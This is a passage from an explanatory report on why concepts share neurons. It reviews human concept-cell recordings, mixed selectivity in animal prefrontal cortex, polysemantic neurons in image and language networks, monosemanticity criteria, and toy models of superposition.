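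Neighbouring neurons showed no such bias. De Falco and colleagues found that the pictures that excited one unit were no more associated than average with those that excited another unit on the same electrode. The hippocampus therefore has no separate area for actors or for family members. The finding is also evidence against the explanation that fits much of the fly's food-smell wiring, where related inputs share cells because their fibres end side by side.

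### Learning that a relative went to Paris

Web pages and patients' ratings cannot show whether a neuron responds to two concepts because the concepts are similar or because they appear together. In one patient, a neuron responded to both Superman and Mr. Incredible, who are similar characters and also come up in the same conversations about cartoons. An experiment can separate the two explanations by presenting unrelated concepts together.

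Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015), in *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, searched in 14 patients for neurons that responded to one picture, such as a member of the patient's family, but not to another, such as the Eiffel Tower. They then showed the patient a composite image of the relative in front of the tower and asked them to learn who had been where. The patients learned most pairs within two or three trials.

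At first, the neuron in this example fired 13.1 times a second for the relative and 3.6 times a second for the tower, which was about its resting rate. After the patient had seen the composite once, its response to the tower alone rose to 7.6 times a second, while its average response to the other landmarks fell slightly. Of 51 units that had responded to a picture before learning, 21 (41%) gained a response to its new partner. Hardly any previously unresponsive units began to respond to a pair, so the association formed in neurons that already represented one member of the pair.

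This is good evidence that presenting two concepts together is enough to make them share neurons, even if they aren't similar. Learning also made the two pictures harder to tell apart from a single unit's activity. A linear classifier using one of the 21 units could identify which picture a patient was seeing with an average accuracy of 72% before learning and 56% afterwards, where guessing would give 50%. Other neurons still distinguish the relative from the tower, so the patient does not confuse them. *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization* (Rey, De Falco and colleagues, 2018) later reported that most neurons with several associated concepts respond to all of them in much the same way.

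After learning, 41% of responsive neurons also responded to a second concept, whereas only about 4% respond to both of two concepts that have long been associated. De Falco and colleagues infer that most of the new responses fade and only a few become permanent. Nobody has followed the same human neurons for long enough to check. The two studies also defined a response differently, which may explain part of the gap. De Falco and colleagues required activity five standard deviations above its resting level, while Ison and colleagues accepted any statistically significant increase that was larger than the increases for other pictures.

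Two things can become associated in this way without appearing in the same picture. Tacikowski, Kalender and colleagues (2024), in *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience*, showed patients a sequence in which only certain images could follow one another, without telling them the rule. The activity of the patients' neurons gradually came to reflect which images were neighbours in the sequence, and continued to do so after the researchers stopped following the rule.

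### Faces that look alike

The responses of the neurons in these experiments don't seem to depend on appearance. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, Rey, Gori and colleagues argue that neurons in the medial temporal lobe mostly don't encode sensory detail, and that the rest of the cortex supplies it when a person recalls a memory.

Cao and colleagues (2025) recorded 3,581 neurons in 19 patients and found some that responded to groups of faces with shared visual features, whether or not the faces were familiar or belonged to the same person. They could predict these neurons' responses to new faces from the features alone. They present this as evidence against the view that such neurons encode faces by association.

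De Falco and colleagues had tried to rule out visual similarity, but they compared the images pixel by pixel, so two photographs of similar noses taken from different angles would score low. Some of the apparently associated people in earlier studies may therefore have shared a neuron because they look alike. Visual similarity cannot explain why a neuron responds to a written name, or why one that responded to a relative began responding to the Eiffel Tower. The region probably contains both neurons that respond to visual features and neurons that respond to associated concepts, and Cao and colleagues suggest that the neurons they recorded form a bridge between perception and memory.

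Shared categories are easier to detect in whole populations than in single cells. In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019) recorded 4,917 units in 25 patients, who looked at ten images from each of ten categories. A classifier trained on the responses to some images in a category could recognise the category from responses to its other images. A classifier trained to identify individual images confused images from the same category more often than images from different ones. This is what one would expect if related images have slightly overlapping patterns, because a classifier can combine small overlaps across thousands of neurons.

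### Keeping episodes apart

The memory theory predicts little overlap even between two dinners at the same table with the same people.

*Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus* (2022) describes a way to look for sparse patterns specific to one item. Patients see a series of words, some repeated. If a few neurons respond strongly to a few of the repeated words, the average response hardly changes, but the distribution of responses gains a long tail. *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* (2025) found such a tail only in the hippocampus, only for items that patients later remembered, and only in neurons whose firing had increased when the item first appeared.

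Kolibius, Roux and colleagues (2023), in *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans*, found neurons that became active when a patient learned a particular combination of pictures and again when the patient remembered it. These neurons did not respond to any single picture every time it appeared, so they were not concept cells. Such a neuron mixes several concepts that are linked because the patient saw them together on one occasion.

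A memory can also link two things without any neuron responding to both. In *Concept and location neurons in the human brain* (Mackay, Reber and colleagues, 2024), patients learned where on a screen various items belonged. One group of neurons responded to the items and another, in the parahippocampal cortex, to locations. Both groups fired more on trials that the patients later remembered. The brain could therefore link an item to its location by activating the two groups together.

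Overall, the recordings fit the theory's claim that hippocampal patterns overlap little, but they fit less well with the idea that only the cortex generalises. In De Falco and colleagues' data, the bias towards associated concepts was, if anything, strongest in the hippocampus, though the differences between regions were not statistically significant.

### Words with similar meanings

Pictures of celebrities are an unrepresentative sample of what people know. Recent experiments have used speech, which covers thousands of concepts in an hour. In 2024, Mohsen Jamali, Ziv Williams and colleagues reported recordings from the prefrontal cortex of people listening to sentences and stories. Some neurons responded selectively to words from one area of meaning, such as food or animals. They responded differently to words that sound the same, such as "sun" and "son", and their response to a word also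 depended on the sentence it was in. These responses look like a code in which related meanings share neurons.

In a 2025 preprint, Melissa Franch, Benjamin Hayden and colleagues reported different results from the hippocampus. They also recorded neurons while people listened to stories, and they compared the neurons' responses with the vectors that language models use to represent words. Individual neurons responded to words from several unrelated categories, but across the population, words with more similar meanings in context generally produced more similar patterns. Among the words closest in meaning, this relation reversed, and more similar meanings tended to produce less similar patterns.

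Franch and colleagues suggest that the reversal protects against noise, since very similar words are the most likely to be confused. It resembles the commenters' view that "dog" should share neurons with "apple" more readily than with "cat", but it applies only to words with very similar meanings. The result also depended on the language model. With an older kind of model that gives a word the same vector in every sentence, even the general relation between similar meanings and similar neural patterns turned negative. The measure of how related two words are is itself an estimate, so the finding needs confirmation.

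All the human results share some weaknesses. Surgeons place the wires where seizures may start, so some of the neurons may lie in diseased tissue. The wires also miss neurons that stay silent during a half-hour session. Recordings from animals avoid the first problem and allow much longer training, but the concepts studied are simpler.

### Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

In these experiments, monkeys and rodents learn tasks with a few variables, such as which object appeared and what to do about it. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, usually respond to several of these variables at once. Neuroscientists long regarded this as a nuisance because it made the responses hard to interpret.

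In 2013, Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues argued that mixed selectivity is useful. They analysed recordings from monkeys that saw two of four objects in sequence and had to remember the objects and their order. On some trials the monkeys had to recognise the sequence, and on others reproduce it. The 12 possible sequences and two types of test made 24 conditions.

The argument depends on the kind of mixture. A neuron's selectivity is linear if each variable adds a fixed amount to its response. The neurons in the rotated code from the beginning of the report are linear in this sense, and a linear readout can do no more with them than with unmixed neurons. In nonlinear mixed selectivity, the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, a neuron might respond to a particular first object only when a recall test is coming, as the third neuron in the cerebellar example responded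 only to A and B together.

Suppose a downstream neuron has to respond to some of the 24 conditions and not to the others. There are 2<sup>24</sup>, or about 16.8 million, ways to divide the conditions. If every neuron is either unmixed or linearly mixed, the activity patterns can vary in only seven independent ways: three for the first object, three for the second and one for the type of test. By a standard result in geometry, a linear readout can then produce at most about 780,000 of the divisions, or 5%. If enough neurons mix the variables nonlinearly in different ways, the 24 patterns become linearly independent, and the readout can produce all the divisions.

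Rigotti and colleagues found that the recorded activity had close to the largest possible number of dimensions. When the monkeys made mistakes, the dimensionality collapsed, even though a decoder could still identify the objects they had seen. On those trials, the activity apparently still represented the separate facts but no longer their combinations.

An experiment with mice gave a similar result. The mice saw two cues in sequence and could work out the correct turn in a maze only from the combination. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports that neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, which is involved in navigation, carried 86% less information about this combination on error trials than on correct ones, although the mice had seen the same cues. Neither experiment proves that losing information about the combinations caused the errors, since inattention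 might have caused both.

These neurons can encode dissimilar variables. A picture of an object and the kind of test to expect have little in common except that both are used in the same decision. The same is true of the two quantities in the multiplication example.

### Are there classes of neurons?

The random features hypothesis proposes that neurons combine variables at random, which should produce a continuous spread of mixtures. If the brain instead assigns certain combinations to certain cells, the mixtures should form clusters.

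In 2014, David Raposo, Matthew Kaufman and Anne Churchland tested whether neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of rats form clusters with similar responses. The rats judged whether a series of flashes, clicks or both came at a high or low rate, and turned left or right to answer. The researchers measured how strongly each neuron responded to the choice and to the type of stimulus, and found that neurons with similar mixtures of the two were no more common than in a random population. Choice and stimulus type seemed to be distributed independently across the neurons, and a readout could still recover either from the population.

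Junya Hirokawa, Adam Kepecs and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in 2019, in the rat orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobe concerned with value. Their rats had to identify odours, some harder to tell apart than others, for rewards of different sizes. A clustering method that used no theory of the task sorted the neurons into distinct groups. Each group's responses matched one quantity in a simple model of how the rats decided, such as the rat's confidence in its answer. Neurons that send signals to the striatum, a region deeper in the brain, mostly tracked the overall value of the choice.

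A neuron that tracks confidence responds to both the difficulty of the odour and whether the answer was right, so it can seem to mix two variables, like the neuron that tracked entropy in the first section.

The two studies differ in brain area, task and analysis, so both may be right. Hirokawa's task also varied more things at once, which made clusters more likely to show up, because a population can look random along two axes and still have clear groups along a third that nobody measured. The prefrontal cortex of monkeys seems to contain both specialized neurons and neurons with mixed responses. In a task where monkeys compared two numbers, *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024) found some neurons that responded only to number, only to order or only to the decision, and others that responded to various mixtures of these.

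### Codes that separate and generalise

Maximal dimensionality prevents generalisation, which is the drawback Hinton and his colleagues saw in orthogonal patterns. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) measured how far this drawback applies to real neurons.

Two monkeys learned to release a button when shown either of two images and to keep holding it when shown either of two others. Correct responses to two of the four images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, all the rules changed without warning, and later they changed back, so the monkeys had to keep track of which set of rules, or context, was in force. After finding out that the rules had changed for one image, they performed above chance on the images they had not yet seen under the new rules. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be divided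 into two groups of four in 35 ways.

The first measure, shattering dimensionality, is the average accuracy of a linear readout over all 35 divisions. For the second, cross-condition generalisation performance, the researchers train a readout to identify the context using only some conditions, such as the rewarded ones, and test it on the others. This is much harder than the usual test, which uses new trials of the same conditions the readout was trained on.

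A small model shows how the two measures trade off. Let $c$ be +1 or −1 depending on the context and $v$ be +1 or −1 depending on whether the trial has a reward. Write the activity of the population as

$$r = c\,a + v\,b + c\,v\,d$$

where $a$, $b$ and $d$ are directions at right angles to one another, with lengths that show how strongly the neurons respond. The last term is the nonlinear mixture. It lets a readout pick out combinations, such as "rewarded in the first context or unrewarded in the second".

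On rewarded trials, the two contexts differ along $a + d$, so a readout that learns from these trials will use that direction. On unrewarded trials, they differ along $a - d$. How well the readout separates the contexts in the new conditions depends on

$$(a + d)\cdot(a - d) = |a|^2 - |d|^2$$

If $d$ is zero, the readout works as well in the new conditions as in the old ones, but no readout can detect the combinations. If $d$ is as long as $a$, as in a typical random code, the separation in the new conditions is zero and the readout performs at chance. At lengths in between, the readout can work in the new conditions while another readout detects the combinations. For example, if $d$ is half as long as $a$, the separation in the new conditions is 60% of that in the old ones, and the combinations remain readable along $d$ if the noise is not too great. Here $a$ corresponds to the part that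 all the apes shared, and $d$ to the part unique to each ape.

Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex, and found this intermediate arrangement. Just before an image appeared, the average accuracy over the 35 divisions was between 0.70 and 0.75 in the three areas. This was higher than in simulated codes that generalised equally well but had no mixture term. Yet readouts for context and for the previous trial's reward both generalised to new conditions. Neurons that responded to a single variable were rare and made no special contribution.

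The balance changed within a trial. After the image appeared, an ordinary readout could still identify the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but a readout trained on some conditions no longer worked at all on the others. On trials where the monkeys made a mistake, generalisation for context was already 0.07 to 0.11 lower in all three areas before the image appeared, while ordinary decoding showed no reliable change. The shared component thus appears to matter for behaviour, though this evidence is correlational, as is the evidence from error trials in the other experiments.

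Each image appears in both contexts, so the images do not explain why conditions in one context share a component. Trials of one context resemble each other only in that they tend to follow one another. As with the relative at the Eiffel Tower, the shared component reflects what occurs together and calls for a common response.

People seem to form such codes quickly. *The shape of our thoughts*, a post by researchers who gave a similar task to patients with electrodes in their brains, describes the hippocampus as important for acquiring and using abstract knowledge. The patients' hippocampal code generalised across conditions only after they had learned to infer the new rules. Telling them how the task worked produced much the same arrangement of activity patterns as trial and error. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* (Chericoni, Diao and colleagues, 2026) used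 a video game in which players chased prey and avoided a predator. The same hippocampal neurons responded to the positions of the player, the prey and the predator, and to where the player was looking. Players had to distinguish the prey from the predator to avoid losing, but the arrangement of the patterns still allowed generalisation across position and gaze.

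## Which concepts share neurons in trained networks, 2016 to 2026

Recordings from brains sample few neurons and few stimuli. In an artificial network, researchers can measure every neuron's activity on millions of inputs, examine its connections and synthesise images that excite it. They still have to judge which of the inputs that excite a neuron are related, and much of the disagreement about these neurons comes from that judgement.

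### One concept in several forms

In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), the nine images that most strongly activated one neuron in an image classifier were all human faces. The neuron also responded to the faces of a cat and a lion. Faces are similar in appearance and meaning, so most people would call this a face neuron rather than a mixture of concepts.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, looked for such variety systematically. The usual way to find out what excited a neuron was to start with a random image and keep adjusting its pixels to raise the neuron's activity. This tended to give a single picture, often a jumble of colours and parts of objects. Nguyen and colleagues took about 1,300 training images from one category, such as "bell pepper", and sorted them into ten clusters by the network activity they produced.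 They averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and started from that average instead of a random image, so that each run produced a different kind of picture.

Nguyen and colleagues studied a version of the classifier AlexNet, which has 1,000 output neurons, one for each category. The "grocery store" neuron responded to rows of produce, to a scene with a cashier and to a shopfront seen from the car park. The "movie theater" neuron responded to rows of seats and to the outside of the building at night. They called such neurons multifaceted. Neurons in the middle layers also responded to varied images, and the variety was greater in higher layers than in lower ones.

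Apples and shopfronts look very different, but they share the "grocery store" neuron because people gave photographs of both the same label and the network was trained to reproduce the labels. Output neurons are therefore poor evidence about which concepts a network combines when the labels don't require it. The middle layers are better evidence, since no label dictates what their neurons respond to. But the clustering method returns as many clusters as the researchers ask for, even when the images vary smoothly, so the number of clusters doesn't show how many distinct facets a neuron has.

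### Cats, foxes and cars

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) credits the supplement to the 2016 paper and *Feature Visualization* (Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, 2017) with perhaps the first explicit reports of unrelated features sharing one neuron in an image classifier. *Feature Visualization* first described the cat-and-car neuron from the beginning of this report.

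Their method synthesises several images at once and penalises them for resembling one another. In simplified form, it maximises

$$\sum_a h(x_a) - \lambda \sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \text{sim}(x_a, x_b)$$

where $h(x_a)$ is the neuron's activity for image $x_a$, sim measures how alike two images are in style, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the neuron detects one property, every image should contain it, however much they differ otherwise.

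For one neuron, a single synthesised image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The diverse images all shared the texture of fur, but some had no eyes and one had upward curves. The researchers then tested real photographs, and those that excited the neuron included a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. A detector of dogs' heads would not be expected to respond to a spoon, so this is good evidence that the neuron detects the texture.

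The cat-and-car neuron's diverse images, by contrast, showed cats, foxes and cars, as did the photographs that activated it most. Images like these led Olah and colleagues to think that the neuron does not detect a property these things share.

The penalty can create misleading differences, and *Feature Visualization* warns that it sometimes adds unrelated details such as eyes. That can't explain the cars, because real photographs of cars excited the neuron too. It is harder to rule out that cats and cars share a property people cannot see. Without constraints, the synthesis produces noisy, fine-grained patterns that excite neurons strongly but don't resemble any object. Researchers suppress these patterns to get recognisable pictures, so the pictures cannot show whether cats and cars have such a pattern in common.

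A third possibility is that the neuron responds to something else so rarely that it never appeared in the tests. Olah and colleagues acknowledged this possibility even for neurons that detect curves, which they had examined in seven ways, including with synthetic curves, rotated photographs and a hand-built copy of the circuit.

The network's connections provide stronger evidence against a hidden shared property, at least for cars and dogs. One layer of InceptionV1 contains a neuron that detects only cars, by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues concluded that the mixing was in some sense deliberate, presumably to save neurons. These are not the same neurons as the cat-and-car one, but they show that a network can combine features it has already separated.

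### Spiders and Spider-Man

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues studied CLIP, an OpenAI network that learned to match images from the internet with the text around them. Some of its neurons resemble the concept cells found in human patients. One neuron responds to photographs of spiders, an image of the word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*.

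A photograph of a spider, a printed word and a man in a red costume look little alike, but they are connected by a name and a story, which CLIP could have learned from captions. The neurons also respond to associated things, though more weakly, according to a passage quoted in Dynamically Typed's *Three times Distill*, much as the Aniston neuron responded to her co-star. But these neurons are atypical. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* notes that the network represents the vast majority of people it recognises with combinations of neurons rather than a dedicated neuron for each.

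A later study, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, found less closely related concepts within single neurons. It measured each neuron's effect on the output through later layers and described that effect as a combination of a few short texts. Each neuron's effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images. The texts for a single neuron were often unrelated, for example ships and cars.

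Ships and cars are both vehicles, so other people might have called them related. The method may also favour dissimilar texts. When the goal is to describe something with as few texts as possible, a second text helps only if it adds something new. Once "car" is on the list, "truck" may add too little to be included.

### Phrases, languages and Canada

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied seven Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Language models predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. For each of more than 100 features, the researchers trained simple classifiers to detect whether the feature was present using only a few neurons, often just one.

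One set of features was 21 compounds, such as "social security" and "prime factors", that mean something different from their separate words. Many single neurons distinguished a compound almost perfectly from other uses of its words. When Gurnee and colleagues tested the same neurons on a much larger sample of text, they found that each also responded to a wide variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

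A researcher who looked only at that neuron's strongest responses would have missed this, and might have described it as a neuron for an unusual German word fragment. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest responses were to the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe".

Neurons in the middle layers looked more specialised. Some responded to almost every token of French text, and another responded to the word "return" only in code written in Go. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the French neuron in the smallest model at zero, its average prediction loss on French text rose by 8%, while its performance on other text hardly changed. In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

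Even these neurons did not match their apparent concepts exactly. The French neuron also responded to French names in other languages, and many of the neurons for programming languages did not respond inside comments. A neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers scored above 0.95 on a standard measure of accuracy, but titles accounted for less than half of its activity, and section headings accounted for the rest. A neuron that seemed to detect ice hockey players responded to Canadian things in general.

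Titles and section headings are so alike that a reader who saw both would probably merge them into one concept. Hockey and Canada are related by association rather than similarity. In each case the researchers started with their own category, and the neuron responded to a different one. Gurnee and colleagues considered the French and programming neurons monosemantic but stressed that this is hard to prove, since proof requires defining French and then searching billions of tokens for rare exceptions.

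### Recipes and erotic stories

A blogger who looked through neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI language model, thought that "polysemantic" was usually the wrong word for them. Most seemed to respond to many different instances of one abstract theme, such as the closing remarks of a sales email or fears about new technology. The neuron closest to a real mixture responded to erotic stories and cooking instructions, but even there the blogger saw a common theme of sensual pleasure and noticed that both kinds of text use the word "cream".

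On this view, neurons represent basic ideas that the network combines into more specific ones. The network can represent the Golden Gate Bridge without a dedicated neuron by combining neurons for suspension bridges, San Francisco and the colour orange. The number of meanings a neuron appears to have also depends on the observer's language. English uses "gate" for openings meant for people and for vehicles, but a speaker of a language with a separate word for each might say that a gate neuron mixes two concepts.

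The blogger did not draw a random sample or ask anyone to rate the neurons without knowing which texts went together. Other evidence suggests that most neurons have no obvious theme. When GPT-4 tried to explain GPT-2 XL's 307,000 neurons, its short explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of them, or 1.7%, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. GPT-4 may have missed themes that a person would see, and a neuron can have one meaning that is hard to put into words, but one would still expect a higher number if most neurons had an obvious theme. Black and colleagues also show a neuron from GPT-2 Medium, a smaller version, that responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions, which are hard to fit under one theme.

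The larger problem is that people can find a theme for almost any two things. Suppose that someone can think of 200 broad themes, such as pleasure, danger or home, and that each fits 10% of concepts, independently of the others. The chance that two random concepts have at least one theme in common is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1^2)^{200} \approx 87\%$$

The chance that some theme covers all of them is 18% for three random concepts and only 0.2% for five. These numbers are invented, but the chance should generally fall as the number of concepts grows. A theme that covers five separate kinds of input is therefore much better evidence than one that covers two.

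A theme can also gain support by correctly predicting a new response, as fur texture did with the spoon. If the recipe neuron detects pleasure, it should respond to descriptions of massages and hot baths. If it detects "cream", it should respond to paint charts but not to recipes for lentil soup. If the cat-and-car neuron detects pairs of shiny round things, such as cats' eyes and cars' headlights, it should also respond to owls and spectacles, though this theme would still not explain its response to cats' legs.

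### Clustering a neuron's inputs

To measure relatedness without relying on one person's sense of a theme, researchers have tried sorting the inputs that excite a neuron into clusters and measuring how far apart the clusters are. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, compared inputs by the part of each that the neuron uses. A neuron multiplies each entry of its input vector by a weight and adds up the results. Foote's neuron embedding is the list of products before the addition:

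$$e = (h_1 w_1,\ h_2 w_2,\ \dots)$$

where $h$ is the input vector and $w$ the weights. The distance between two embeddings is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

In principle, this can detect a hidden shared property. Suppose a neuron's three inputs signal whiskers, headlights and roundness, and a cat gives (2, 0, 1) while a car gives (0, 2, 1). With weights of (1, 1, 0), the neuron receives a total of 2 for each. The embeddings are (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), at a distance of 1, because the cat and the car activate the neuron through different inputs. With weights of (0, 0, 2), the totals are again 2, but both embeddings are (0, 0, 2) and the distance is 0, because only roundness contributes to the total.

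Foote applied the method to GPT-2 Small with 10,000 texts. For each neuron, he collected up to 100 examples that raised its activity to at least 75% of its highest known level, then merged clusters until those remaining were more than 0.5 apart. The median distance was 0.21 within clusters and 0.73 between them. Including the weights made the clusters more distinct, as the medians without them were 0.31 and 0.63.

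Foote found that neurons with several related but distinct behaviours were quite common. One neuron had six clusters, two of which concerned numbers of events. Another had two behaviours, one with nearly 50 times as many examples as the other. Someone who read 20 of its examples at random would have about a 67% chance of seeing only the more common behaviour. With 100 examples, the chance would be 14%.

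The method merges clusters until they are more than 0.5 apart, so the distance of 0.73 could hardly have been small. Foote gives no chance baseline, but one could be made by measuring the distances between clusters from different neurons in the same layer. If clusters on the same neuron are closer together than this baseline, related concepts are more likely to share a neuron, and if they are further apart, unrelated concepts are. De Falco and colleagues made this kind of comparison in patients, between pictures that shared a neuron and pictures that did not.

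The comparison would need a measure of distance that is the same for every neuron, whereas Foote's depends on each neuron's weights. It would also need to account for coarse clustering, which hides the most closely related pairs by merging them. For example, if cats and foxes fall into one cluster, they count as a single concept, and the only pair left to measure is cats and cars.

Another weakness of Foote's embedding is that it depends on the axes used to describe the input. For example, with weights (1, 1), the inputs (2, 0) and (0, 2) have embeddings (2, 0) and (0, 2), at a distance of 1. Rotating everything by 45 degrees turns the inputs into (1.41, 1.41) and (−1.41, 1.41) and the weights into (0, 1.41). The neuron still receives 2 from each input, but both embeddings are now (0, 2) and the distance is 0. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, there is no particular reason to expect a language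 model's features to line up with the axes of the vector that these neurons receive. A small distance therefore does not prove that two inputs excite a neuron for the same reason.

### Chance baselines and swapped patches

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, did include chance baselines. They studied ResNet-50, an image classifier, and took the 50 image patches that most excited each neuron. They used CLIP to turn each patch into a vector and sorted the vectors into two to five clusters. The index multiplies three scores:

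$$\text{PSI} = \hat{S} \times \hat{Q} \times \hat{D}$$

$\hat{S}$ measures how well separated the clusters are, $\hat{Q}$ measures how closely they match the labels of the original images, and $\hat{D}$ measures how clearly CLIP can name each cluster. Each score is adjusted so that chance is 0.5, so the chance level for the product of all three is 0.125.

In the last group of layers, a randomly chosen real neuron scored higher than a randomised one 98.7% of the time, according to Gupta and Kumar's table. (One sentence in the text gives 59.9%, apparently by mistake, since the introduction gives about 99%.) Scores were also higher in that group than in the one before it, which Gupta and Kumar took to mean that polysemantic neurons become more common with depth. But the index may suit deeper neurons better, because it is built on object labels and names, and deeper neurons respond more to objects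 and less to textures.

Gupta and Kumar's baseline for cluster separation has a flaw. They produced it by rotating all of a neuron's vectors at random, but a rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the clusters should be just as well separated afterwards. It is hard to see how the separation score could tell real neurons from randomised ones, yet their table reports that it did so perfectly.

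Shuffling the cluster assignments for $\hat{Q}$ tests whether the clusters match the labels, but not whether the neuron is responsible for the match. CLIP already places images of the same kind close together, so 50 patches chosen at random might also form clusters that match their labels. A baseline of random patches would address this.

The index $\hat{D}$ depends on how clearly each cluster can be named, not on how related the clusters are, so a neuron for dogs and wolves could score as high as one for dogs and cars. The rankings were also unstable. When Gupta and Kumar used a different version of CLIP's text component to name the clusters of 200 neurons, the new naming scores had a correlation of only about 0.21 with the original ones. When they used 40 patches instead of 50, the new ranking of neurons had a correlation of about 0.42 with the original.

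Gupta and Kumar went further than Foote by changing the images and measuring the neurons' responses. For each of ten high-scoring neurons, they replaced the patch that excited it most. A replacement from the same cluster raised the neuron's activity by 0.15 on average, relative to its typical range, while one from an unrelated neuron lowered it.

A patch from the neuron's other cluster also lowered its response. This is puzzling because that patch was among the 50 that excited the neuron most, and if the neuron detects both kinds of thing, either should excite it. Perhaps the new patch clashed with the rest of the image. A clearer test would present each kind of patch alone, then remove the visual detail that defines one cluster and check whether the neuron still responds to the other.

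### Five criteria for a single meaning

Better measurements would not settle every dispute, because researchers define "a single meaning" differently. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 paper, identifies five criteria in current use and argues that the same unit can pass one and fail another. The table applies these criteria to two neurons described above. The verdicts are rough judgements and do not come from the paper.

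| Criterion | "Grocery store" neuron | Cat-and-car neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to a coherent set of inputs | By category, but not by appearance | No |
| Reliably detects one concept | Mostly | No |
| Has a short description | Yes | Only as a list |
| Plays one causal role | Yes, it supports one label | Unclear |
| Cannot be split into smaller parts | No | No |

Numerical scores also depend on the criterion chosen. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) divides a neuron's response to its strongest feature by the sum of its responses to all features, and counts the neuron as monosemantic if the result is above 0.999, a threshold the paper describes as arbitrary. A neuron with a response of 1 to cats and 0.01 to cars scores 0.990, which falls below the threshold. The score doesn't measure whether features are related, so a neuron that responds equally to cats and dogs scores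 0.5, the same as one that responds equally to cats and cars.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) instead measures how well a written explanation predicts a unit's activity on new inputs, compared with an uninformative guess. This score is high when the explanation captures a clear main theme, and a rare second meaning may hardly lower it. For Foote's neuron with the 50-to-1 split, an explanation of the common behaviour alone would fit about 98% of the strong examples. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) describes other scores that use a separate network to measure whether the inputs are similar. Such a score would probably be lower for the spider neuron if the separate network compared only appearance, but might not be if that network had learned from captions.

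*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that only two criteria determine whether a unit has a single meaning. The unit must correspond to one variable that affects the network's computation, and splitting the unit further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. On this view, coherent inputs are evidence of a single meaning but not part of its definition, and a short description is a convenience for people.

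The causal criterion is hard to apply to the cat-and-car neuron. The neuron sends the same signal along the same connections whether a cat or a car excited it, so its direct effect is the same for both. Later layers can distinguish the two only by combining its signal with those of other neurons. Researchers would have to trace those combinations to find out whether the network treats "cat or car" as one variable or uses the neuron to help represent two separate variables.

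The other criterion depends on what one wants to explain. The activity of the "grocery store" neuron may be enough to explain why the classifier labels a photograph "grocery store". But Nguyen and colleagues found that some images synthesised to excite this neuron were, to the network, more like figs than a shop. Explaining why the classifier might mistake a pile of figs for a grocery store requires separating the neuron's response to fruit from its response to shopfronts.

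## Sharing through lack of room and sharing by accident, 2022 to 2026

Disputes about neurons like the "grocery store" one are hard to settle because nobody has a complete list of the features that a trained classifier uses. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing the features themselves and training a very small network on them. They can also make the features independent, so that the presence of one gives no information about the others. Because these features have no meanings and occur together only by chance, relatedness can't be the reason if they share neurons.

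Experiments of this kind have found two other reasons why features share a neuron. A network may have too few neurons for its features, or its random starting weights may happen to favour the same neuron for two features while other neurons stay unused.

### Five features in two neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to squeeze a list of feature strengths into a smaller number of neurons and then reconstruct the list. Each feature was absent with a fixed probability and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. The activities of the neurons are $h = Wf$, where $f$ is the list of strengths and the columns of the table $W$ are the feature directions. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction,

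$$\lVert f - \text{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b) \rVert^2$$

with each feature's error multiplied by its importance. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ adds a constant, called a bias, to each readout. The table $W^\top W$ contains the inner products of all the directions. Apart from the bias, each readout is therefore the feature's own signal plus interference, as in the first section, until the ReLU changes it.

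With five features and two neurons, the code the network learned depended on sparsity. When the features were dense (present in most or all inputs), the network gave the two most important ones orthogonal directions and ignored the other three. Elhage and colleagues found that when each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four of them in two pairs. The two features in each pair had opposite directions, and the pairs were at right angles to each other. At 90%, the network stored all five, with their directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

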